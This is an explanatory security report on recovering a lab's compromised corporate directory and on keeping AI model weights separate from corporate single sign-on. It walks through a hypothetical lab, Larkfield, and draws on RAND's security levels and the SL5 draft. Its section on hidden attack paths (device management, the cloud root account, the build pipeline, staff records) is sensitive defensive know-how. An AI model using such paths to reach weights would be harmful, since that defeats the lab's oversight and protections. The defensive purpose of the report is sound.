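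Restoring the old directory preserves the company's users and groups, but it also brings back years of permissions that nobody remembers granting. An intruder could have hidden a permission of his own among them. According to rpeckham, Microsoft's responders find far too broad permissions in critical parts of many directories and remove those the company doesn't need.

A restored domain also keeps the backup key that can decrypt passwords and other secrets users save on their Windows computers, and Microsoft offers no supported way to replace it. A reader's comment under rpeckham's post quotes Microsoft's documentation, which recommends moving users to a new domain if someone steals the key. A Microsoft employee replied that fast recovery comes first and that a new forest or domain would follow.

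A new directory avoids these remnants, but staff have to recreate accounts and permissions and reconnect every computer and application. The published durations are of limited help in estimating how long that takes.

| Work | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Maersk restored Active Directory from the surviving copy | 9 days | The Daily Swig |
| Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications | 10 days | Steinberg and colleagues, partly; Maersk's chairman |
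| Maersk recovered fully | Nearly 2 months, or 3 | Steinberg and colleagues; Infosecurity Magazine |
| Agencies stay disconnected during eviction | 3–5 days, planned | CISA |
| Agencies put new controls on administrators afterwards | 60 days, planned | CISA |

The ten-day figure comes from a talk by Maersk's chairman, reported in ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. He said such work would normally take six months, according to Supply Chain Dive. Deloitte, which helped Maersk, says rebuilding the company's core IT took five weeks. Maersk had about 10,000 extra people from Deloitte and IBM, so a smaller company may not be able to work as fast. CISA's figures are planned times, and agencies may have needed longer.

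None of these companies or agencies reports how long it takes to create a large directory from nothing. Banks's estimate is the closest available figure, and it implies that Maersk might have needed more than five weeks without the surviving copy. A sensible middle course is to restore and clean the old directory so that people can work, then move them to a new one over the following months. Larkfield's office domain probably has far fewer applications than Maersk's, so Larkfield could start on the new domain sooner.

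### Emergency accounts

An emergency account, or break-glass account, is an administrator account that a company keeps for when nobody can sign in normally. For Entra ID, rpeckham recommends keeping one or two, with their passwords stored offline. The company exempts these accounts from conditional access rules, so that a mistaken rule can't lock out every administrator, and monitors them for any use.

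Because these accounts are exempt, an intruder who gets the password to one avoids the rules that would have required a managed laptop. Larkfield can still register a security key for each account and store the keys in two different safes. An intruder who is already an administrator can reset the accounts or add his own key, so responders should check the accounts' history before relying on them. Microsoft also advises resetting the accounts' passwords during recovery and keeping as few of these accounts as possible.

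Responders can also exempt themselves from access rules without noticing, because Entra ID automatically excludes the administrator who writes a rule from it. rpeckham advises excluding the emergency account instead. Otherwise, someone who writes five rules on the first night could be exempt from all of them, and so less protected than anyone else in the company.

A provider outage also calls for emergency accounts, but an account inside the provider doesn't help if the provider itself is down.

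| What has failed | Does an emergency account in Entra ID work? | What else Larkfield needs |
|---|---|---|
| AD FS or the office domain | Yes, if the account exists only in the cloud | Nothing |
| An access rule that locks everybody out | Yes, if the rule exempts the account | Nothing |
| Entra ID | No | A local account on each essential system |
| Trust in the whole tenant | Perhaps, after a check of its history | Local accounts the tenant's administrators can't change |

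Larkfield should have local accounts for its cloud provider, cluster, network equipment and doors. Each account opens only one system, but the identity provider won't log its use, so each system should send an alert when its local account is used, to a place that the tenant's administrators don't control. The weight store needs local access for repairs, but Larkfield could require two people to open it and leave the weights encrypted while they work.

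Four times a year, two people could take the keys from a safe, sign in, check that the alert reached somebody and record how long it took. They should include a test with the badge system switched off, because, as Maersk found in Copenhagen, a company's doors can stop working along with its computers.

### Larkfield's first 72 hours

Suppose Larkfield has about 600 employees and still uses AD FS. At 09:00 on a Monday, an analyst finds a cloud sign-in with no matching AD FS entry. Other logs show that somebody copied the whole office directory three weeks earlier. Larkfield has an offline backup from five weeks ago, before the first sign of the intruder.

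| Hours | Identity | Training, serving and weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Responders call one another from a printed list and meet in person | Staff close the weight store and stop new jobs and software releases |
| 2–8 | They unpack clean laptops, set up a separate tenant for messages, take out the emergency keys and disconnect the office network | A second team checks who could administer the cluster and the serving machines, then decides what can keep running |
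| 8–24 | They restore a controller in isolation, clean it and make the first krbtgt reset at hour 20; in the cloud, they appoint new administrators, end federation and remove added identity providers | Training stops at its last saved state if the team has any doubt; serving continues if it passes the check |
| 24–48 | They make the second krbtgt reset at hour 31, build new controllers, revoke sessions and review OAuth grants | The weight store stays closed |
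| 48–72 | They enroll the first employees in person | The second team replaces the cluster's signing keys and machine secrets, then restarts training |

The training cluster signs its own tokens for programs, so a running job doesn't need the office directory. But if the cluster's administrators sign in through the corporate tenant, the intruder could have started a job or changed a trust rule as one of them. Larkfield should let training continue only if logs that the intruder couldn't edit rule this out. With 3,200 AI chips at an assumed $2 an hour each, a full 72-hour pause costs about $460,000, far less than Larkfield would lose if the intruder copied the weights.

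A job also saves its progress as weights, so a job that continues while the store is closed has to save them to storage within the cluster. The second team must protect that storage as part of the weight environment.

The machines that serve customers already have the weights in memory and don't need the weight store until they restart. If Larkfield has 200 of them and 1 percent fail each day, it loses about six in three days, which it can probably tolerate. Customers sign in through a separate directory, so the repair doesn't affect them. Larkfield can keep the service running only if office administrators had no access to these machines. If they did, the intruder could have copied the weights from memory, and Larkfield has to shut the service down until it has rebuilt the machines.

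Enrolling 600 employees at ten minutes each takes 100 hours. Staff at four desks can enroll 240 of them in ten hours on the third day, starting with those who operate essential systems. rpeckham suggests video calls in which employees show a work badge. This may be necessary for remote staff who need an ordinary account, but anyone who can reach the weight environment should come in person. The restored directory still lists everyone who left in the past five weeks, so staff have to compare it with the payroll before anyone signs in.

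By hour 72, Larkfield could plausibly have a small working directory and email for 240 people, but it would not be sure it had removed the intruder. CISA allows three to five days for disconnection alone, and that follows an investigation Larkfield would have barely begun.

CISA leaves the decision to reconnect to senior leaders and wants them to know which risks remain. Before reconnecting the office network, Larkfield's leaders should have evidence that:

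- the investigators know how the intruder got in and have closed that route;
- the restored backup is older than his first known action;
- a test ticket made with the old krbtgt key and a test assertion signed with the old AD FS certificate both fail;
- a named person has vouched, from a clean device, for every administrator, application, identity provider and OAuth grant;
- staff have rebuilt or checked every computer that will connect, and the others stay off.

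A patient intruder might go unnoticed through all of this. CISA asks agencies to watch closely for weeks after they reconnect because the SolarWinds attackers waited so long between actions.

Larkfield should reopen the weight store last, to two readers first and then to the other ten. Before then, it could run the repaired identity provider for two weeks and compare every token it issues with those that relying parties accept. It also has to find out what happened in the three weeks before Monday by checking the store's record of reads against the amount of data that left the network. If those records are missing, Larkfield should assume the attacker may already have the weights.

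## Keeping model weights out of reach of the corporate sign-on

Larkfield's responders had to close the weight store in the first two hours of recovery because it accepted sign-ins from a tenant the intruder might have controlled. If the store had not relied on that tenant, Larkfield's office network would still have been badly damaged, but its weights would probably have been safe. How far a lab should separate its weight store from its corporate sign-on depends mainly on which attackers it expects.

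### RAND's identity measures, level by level

The RAND (2024) report that defined the five security levels also describes a benchmark system for each, based largely on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies. The benchmarks estimate the minimum a lab would need, and RAND does not offer them as a certification standard. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

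| Level | New identity measures | New limits on access to weights | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Single sign-on; a second factor, usually a text message or an app | Relevant groups of employees only | No number given |
| SL2 | Hardware security keys, used again after a short period such as 60 seconds | Internal network or VPN only; weights stay on servers | No number given |
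| SL3 | Two people approve changes to sensitive code; nobody has permanent access | 100 people may run code with limited output, 50 may use an isolated network, 20 may make copies | 2 |
| SL4 | A wait of at least 24 hours before changes to the weight interface take effect | Hardware limits how much data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Keys that nobody can recover if lost; nobody works alone | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that never releases the weights | 8 |

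RAND lists single sign-on as a protection at SL1, because a company with fewer ways to sign in has fewer to defend, and it doesn't tell labs to abandon it at higher levels. The difficulty starts at SL3, which requires two independent layers, each of which should hold even if the other has failed completely. Suppose Larkfield's weight store checks a reader's group membership in the corporate tenant, then asks for approval on a web page that uses the same sign-on. An intruder who can forge tokens gets past both checks, so Larkfield has only one layer.

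RAND says that at SL3 no third-party service should have access to the weights. It doesn't say whether a rented identity provider counts as one. But if a token from the provider is enough to get access to the weights, anyone who controls the provider can get access too, so a cautious lab would apply the rule to the provider.

One of RAND's measures limits theft even when an attacker signs in as an authorized user. At SL3, researchers may run their own code on the weights if the server limits how much data the code can output, for example to 1 GB per person per month. With 12 readers, Larkfield would release at most 12 GB a month, so a thief using all their accounts would need about 83 months to copy a one-terabyte model. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the whole, which shortens this to about eight months.

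An intruder who could create accounts would get around the per-account limit, since 1,000 fake accounts could together copy the terabyte in a month. RAND therefore recommends also setting a fixed maximum, such as 50, on the number of accounts that have an allowance. Larkfield has to enforce that maximum at the store, because an intruder who controlled the corporate directory could raise any limit set in the directory.

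The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab cuts access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about whether output limits work. RAND's figures of 100, 50 and 20 people are therefore better used as a starting point than as measured thresholds.

### The SL5 Standard and the industry's guidance

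In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of a standard for the highest security level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It is meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. Development, training and internal use of the most sensitive models would take place on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, systems that handle the weights directly would sit in "Weight Enclaves", each of which occupies a single building and runs only approved and signed code.

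The draft requires two authorized people for sensitive operations on weights or on the keys that protect them. At least one must be a custodian, someone with the highest of five levels of vetting. A lab can enforce the rule by using an approval system or by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person holds all of it. Thiergart and colleagues consider the rule especially important because private companies can't vet their staff as thoroughly as governments can.

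The section on identification and authentication covers only AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. Before receiving sensitive data, each chip must prove its identity with a key built into its hardware and show that it is running authorized firmware. The draft doesn't explain how people should sign in. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare and leaves most others to existing US government baselines. A lab that followed only the draft's own text could therefore authenticate its chips thoroughly and still give people access through its corporate tenant.

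The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Foundational Security Practices* recommends that two or more administrators cooperate on security-critical tasks, that staff use phishing-resistant authentication, and that labs avoid permanent credentials. It also recommends extra protection, such as security keys, for access to the most privileged parts of a network. The recommendations are sensible, but they include no numbers or tests and don't address whether those administrators may depend on the same identity provider.

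### What the labs have said about themselves

OpenAI's June 2024 account of its research infrastructure is now mainly of historical interest. At the time, staff signed in through Entra ID, and an in-house service granted temporary access to sensitive resources. Several people had to approve access to the storage that held research weights. OpenAI did not say whether an Entra ID administrator could have impersonated all of these approvers. After the Hugging Face incident, it moved some weights into restricted storage, but this doesn't show how staff now sign in there.

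When Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its most capable models in May 2025, it said that two people had to authorize access to weights and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as revised that year, recommends RAND's security levels for models with certain dangerous capabilities. The recommendation describes a goal but gives little information about how anyone signs in.

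These are all the companies' own statements, and none came with results from an outside test of the sign-in system. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed to the SL5 draft, though Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. The SL5 Task Force's own page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, says that current best practice at frontier labs does not reach SL5. That judgement is probably well informed, because people from the labs take part in the group, but the page gives no evidence about any particular company.

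### Four designs for Larkfield

Larkfield could arrange sign-in to its weight store in four ways.

- **One provider.** The corporate tenant signs everybody in. For the weight store, it also requires a security key, a managed laptop and a fresh sign-in.
- **Second tenant.** The store accepts tokens only from a second Entra ID tenant. The dozen readers have separate accounts and laptops for it, and its administrators have no role in the office tenant.
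- **Separate provider.** Larkfield runs a small identity provider with different software, its own administrators and its own laptops. A hardware module holds the signing key.
- **Local keys.** The store has its own list of the readers' security keys and requires a signature from one of them for each request. It accepts no tokens from any identity provider.

The table shows how each design performs before Larkfield adds two-person approval.

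| What the attacker has | One provider | Second tenant | Separate provider | Local keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen session | An office session fails; a live session on the store works | Works only if stolen from a weight laptop | Works only if stolen from a weight laptop | No session to copy, but malware can alter a request |
| A stolen signing key | Opens the store | An office federation key fails; a Microsoft key opens it | Only Larkfield's separate key opens it | No such key exists |
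| Control of an identity administrator | Any powerful office administrator can get in | Only the second tenant's administrators can | Only the separate provider's administrators can | Only someone who can edit the key list can |
| A flaw across the platform | Opens the store | Opens the store | Fails, but Larkfield's own software may have flaws | Fails, but the store's software may have flaws |
| A leaked machine secret | Works if the program can read the store or change its groups | An office secret fails; one from the second tenant may work | An office secret fails; one from the separate environment may work | Works if it belongs to a program that reads weights |

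If one provider handles sign-on for both the office and the weight store, a thief who copies an authorized user's office cookie still needs her security key to open the store. But she reads email on the same laptop, so malware that arrives by email can wait until she opens the store and then use her session. A second tenant at the same provider and a separate provider protect her about equally well, because both give her a laptop that never opens email. With local keys, there is no session to copy. Malware on the weight laptop could still show her one request while her key signs another, so someone else should check large requests on a different machine.

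An attacker with a stolen signing key can forge credentials and skip sign-in, where the corporate tenant applies its extra rules, so relying on that tenant alone gives no protection. A second tenant with no federation would reject assertions signed with a key stolen from the office AD FS server, but it would not help against a key stolen from Microsoft. A separate provider is safe from both thefts, but attackers can target its own key and signing service instead. Local keys avoid this problem because the store holds only public keys, which cannot be used for signing.

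A hostile administrator of the office tenant can register a new security key in a reader's name or add himself to the readers' group. A second tenant limits this power to its own few administrators, but a Global Administrator there can also take over cloud storage without impersonating a reader. If Larkfield uses a separate identity provider, the provider's administrators need no rights over the store's machines, so different people can do the two jobs. A single provider administrator could still create a fake reader, however. With local keys, the person who edits the key list can do the same, though the store can refuse any change that lacks two signatures.

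The actor-token flaw of 2025 affected every tenant, so a second tenant would not have protected against it. A separate provider avoids Microsoft's mistakes but exposes Larkfield to mistakes in software that fewer people examine. Larkfield can reduce that risk by keeping the server off the internet. Local keys need less software, though a flaw in one model of security key could affect every reader. Larkfield could buy its security keys from two makers, much as Thiergart and colleagues require network encryptors from two suppliers for a similar reason.

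**A leaked machine secret.** The choice of design matters least when a machine secret leaks, because the designs deal with people's access and it is mostly programs that read the weights. With one provider, a thief could get to the weights using the secret of any office program that can edit the readers' group. The other designs prevent this, because the weight store doesn't accept office credentials. But training jobs still need access, and anyone who steals a job's credential can read whatever the job can. Larkfield has to protect these jobs with short-lived workload credentials, and eventually with chips that prove their identity in hardware.

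Larkfield could also combine two designs by requiring both a token from the corporate tenant and a signature from a local key. Neither an intruder in the tenant nor someone who stole a key could then open the store with that access alone. This is probably the best arrangement for a lab that can't yet run a separate provider. Its main drawback is that nobody can open the store when Entra ID is down.

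### Hidden links between the office and the weight store

Even if the model weights have a separate sign-in page, people who run the corporate sign-on may still be able to gain access to them. To check, Larkfield can list what an office administrator can change, then trace what each change would let him change next. Three of these paths lead to the weights, and a fourth starts in the staff records, which more people can edit.

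```
office administrator > device management > weight laptop > open session > weights
office administrator > mailbox > password reset > cloud root account > weights
office administrator > code repository > build pipeline > store software > weights
staff records > automatic account > false "reader" > weights
```

**Device management software** installs updates and settings on a company's computers. If the office system also manages the laptops used to access model weights, an intruder who controls that system can install malware on them. Those laptops therefore need their own management system, or staff who update them by hand, which is tedious but feasible when only a dozen people have access.

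The **cloud root account** controls everything Larkfield rents from its cloud provider. Its recovery email address may be a shared office mailbox set up when the company was small. An intruder who can read that mailbox could reset the root password and take over the weight store, whatever identity provider it uses. Larkfield should use a recovery address outside the office tenant and keep the account's security key in a safe that takes two people to open.

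The **build pipeline** turns source code into the program that guards the weights, so anyone who can change that code can remove the program's checks. Larkfield should build the store's software on separate machines and have two reviewers sign each version with local keys. RAND warns that this approval is worthless if someone can force a change through or edit the files directly. The 24-hour wait at SL4 guards against an intruder who controls several employees' laptops and could use them to propose and approve a change overnight.

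Many companies create accounts automatically from staff records. Someone who can edit those records could enter a false transfer to the weights team and get an account in the supposedly separate system. A help desk that can replace lost security keys poses a similar risk. Only custodians should enroll or replace keys for the weight store, and they should do it in person.

**Backups** are a link between the corporate sign-on and the weights because a backup program has to read what it copies. If office administrators run the program, Larkfield should encrypt the weights before the program reads them and keep the decryption key in the weight environment. Backups of the key list also need protection, because restoring last month's list may give access back to someone who has since left.

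**Shared administrators** are the easiest link to overlook. One engineer may have separate accounts for the office and the weight environment but keep both passwords in the same password manager. Different people should do the two jobs if the lab can afford it. RAND's experts also described emergency access for engineers, lawyers or compliance staff that bypassed several layers of protection, sometimes by giving them every relevant encryption key. Larkfield should look for these arrangements too, since an organization chart may not show them.

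When Larkfield has a trusted colleague test the store with a dummy file, the colleague should therefore also control device management, staff records and the backup system for the day. She could miss most of the paths above if she had only a tenant administrator's powers.

### Two approvals that the identity provider cannot supply

Suppose one of the dozen readers wants to copy a model to a new group of serving machines. Her laptop sends the store this request:

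```
request      { "action": "copy weights",
               "model": "speech-4, fingerprint 9c1e...",
               "to": "serving machines, building 2",
               "not_after": 1791374400,
               "nonce": "u8Kd2..." }

approval 1   signature from key 0417 (reader)
approval 2   signature from key 0032 (custodian)
```

The store then follows these steps:

1. It sends the request to a custodian's separate machine, which displays the model and the destination.
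2. The reader and the custodian each sign the whole request with their own security keys.
3. The store verifies both signatures against its list and confirms that the keys belong to two different people. Otherwise, a reader with a spare key could approve her own request.
4. It checks that the request has not expired and that nobody has used it before.
5. It asks the key service, which holds the decryption key in a hardware module, to release the weights for this destination only.

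The key service should verify the signatures itself. If it relies on the store to confirm that two people approved, an intruder who controls the store's software can skip the first four steps.

Many companies handle such approvals on a web page behind single sign-on. This normally prevents one dishonest employee from approving a request alone, but an intruder who can forge tokens can sign in first as the reader and then as the custodian. The page would then record approvals from two people, though the intruder made both.

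To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that each year an attacker has a 2 percent chance (p) of compromising each of the two approvers, independently of the other, and a 1 percent chance (q) of compromising the identity provider they both rely on.

| Arrangement | Chance that the attacker can approve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One approver, through the provider | q + (1 − q)p | 2.98% |
| Two approvers, through the same provider | q + (1 − q)p² | 1.04% |
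| Two approvers, with keys the store checks itself | p² | 0.04% |

Adding the second person removes about two thirds of the risk, and taking the provider out of the approval removes nearly all the rest. The last figure is too low for a real lab, because one attacker might deceive or bribe both people, and the custodian might approve a plausible request without reading it. Still, the second person adds little protection against an intruder who controls a provider that both approvers use. A co-signer, which adds its own signature to the provider's token, could also serve as the second authority if nobody who runs the provider can control it.

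Splitting the decryption key gives stronger protection than a software rule. Suppose the key is 1011. The reader's device holds a random number, 0110, and the custodian's holds 1101. Writing 1 where their digits differ and 0 where they match gives 1011. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key, so nobody can bypass the rule by editing the store's program. The complete key exists only when the two parts are combined, which should happen inside the hardware module.

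Larkfield then has to plan for lost devices. At SL5, RAND wants no recovery route, so if the key is lost, the data is lost too. A lab that might lose its only copy of a model would understandably hesitate to accept this. It could instead let any two of five custodians rebuild the key, which makes a permanent loss much less likely but gives a thief more pairs of people to target.

Larkfield should have two people approve a training job's program and destination once, for a limited period, because the job may read weights thousands of times a day and they can't approve every read. It makes sense for them to approve rarer actions one at a time, such as copying a full model, adding a reader, changing the store's code or raising its output limit.

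### Cost, speed and the people who leave

The equipment is cheap. If 12 readers and 3 administrators each need a $2,000 laptop and two $50 security keys, Larkfield pays $31,500. Two engineers to run the system might cost another $600,000 a year. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so the first year's bill would be less than 1 percent of the cost of training even a model of that generation.

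Security staff are the larger expense. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company, whichever is larger. For Larkfield, which has 600 employees, that means 30 people. SL4 calls for about 100, which would be one in six Larkfield employees. A small lab might reasonably decide that it can't afford SL4, but it should then ask whether it can safely hold a model that needs SL4.

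Researchers have good reason to worry that these restrictions would slow their work. RAND acknowledges that many current workflows, including popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals, need full access to the weights and would not meet its SL3 rules. Thiergart and colleagues go further and prohibit interactive coding inside the enclaves, so a researcher would have to test and sign a program before running it there. That would be a serious loss for someone who normally tries twenty small changes in an afternoon.

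However, much research doesn't need direct access and can continue under the ordinary sign-on. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a lab can store weights on a few secured servers, while knowledge of how to build models is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. They suggest that a lab might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its research methods at level 2. So Larkfield could keep single sign-on for its code and documents and impose the strict system only where weights are readable. An intruder in the office could still steal its methods, and the paper warns that such a theft could save a rival years of work.

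With a second system, Larkfield also has to remove departing staff separately, which single sign-on avoids. It can automate this by letting the office's staff records system send the weight store one kind of message, an instruction to disable a named person's access. The records system should not be able to add anyone or restore access. An intruder who controlled it could then lock out all twelve readers but could not give himself access.

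Access should also lapse after 30 days unless a custodian renews it. If the leaver message fails and the custodian doesn't renew, a former employee keeps access for at most 30 days, and for 15 on average. Larkfield should still collect the person's security key on their last day.

### Microsoft's retired administrative forest

Microsoft's experience is the most serious argument against separate identity systems. Microsoft used to recommend that large organizations put their Active Directory administrators in a separate forest, often called a red forest. Administrators signed in there from dedicated computers, and the organization's ordinary domains trusted the forest. An intruder in an ordinary domain would then find no powerful accounts to steal.

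Microsoft no longer recommends the forest as the default because it was expensive and complicated to run, and did little for organizations moving their systems to the cloud. It now favours strong protection for administrators' accounts and computers within a company's normal identity system. It still considers the older design suitable in unusual cases, such as isolated networks and organizations with exceptional security needs.

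The retirement is a good reason not to build a second identity system for all of Larkfield's administrators. A team that struggles to maintain one directory will probably neglect a second, and an old, unpatched identity server could be worse than none. But the red forest had to administer almost everything a company owned, so it needed trusts and connections throughout the network. The weight store's system serves a dozen people for one purpose, and neither it nor the office system has to trust the other. It also resembles the isolated cases in which Microsoft still accepts separation. Local keys suit it better than a small copy of the corporate directory because they need much less maintenance.

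### Which designs could meet SL3, SL4 and SL5

RAND doesn't rate these four designs, so the judgements here are inferences from its measures. They cover only identity, and meeting a level also requires the rest of that level's benchmark, from guards to software testing.

| Design | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | No, unless the store adds its own key check | No | No |
| Second tenant | Plausible, if the store adds its own key check | Unlikely | No |
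| Separate provider | Yes, with two-person approval | Plausible, if Larkfield runs it in isolation | Unlikely |
| Local keys | Yes, with two-person approval | Plausible | The only plausible candidate |

A single identity provider falls short of SL3 because a forged token defeats all its extra rules at once. A local key check and output limits enforced by the weight store would give Larkfield protections that an office intruder couldn't remove, which should stop a criminal group like Storm-0501. A dishonest employee is harder to stop because some employees are authorized to read the weights. Against that threat, the two-person rule matters more than the choice of provider.

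At SL4, Larkfield has to expect attacks from state intelligence services, which may know of unpublished flaws. Every tenant on a shared identity platform depends on the same code and signing keys, so the platform is a poor choice for one of four independent layers. RAND also suspects that standard cloud services can't provide the isolation SL4 requires for stored weights. A separate identity provider on Larkfield's own machines could be part of an SL4 system. Local keys would probably be safer because they give an attacker less software to search for flaws. Larkfield would still need hardware limits on output and at least two more layers that don't depend on anyone's identity.

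At SL5, even a well-run separate provider has a signing key and administrators that a determined state could target for years. Local keys remove both targets, but they are only a small part of what SL5 requires. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. Some of its experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states, while others thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch to it within six months. That timetable depends on buildings and chips that take years to prepare, but Larkfield could start enrolling its twelve readers' keys this month.
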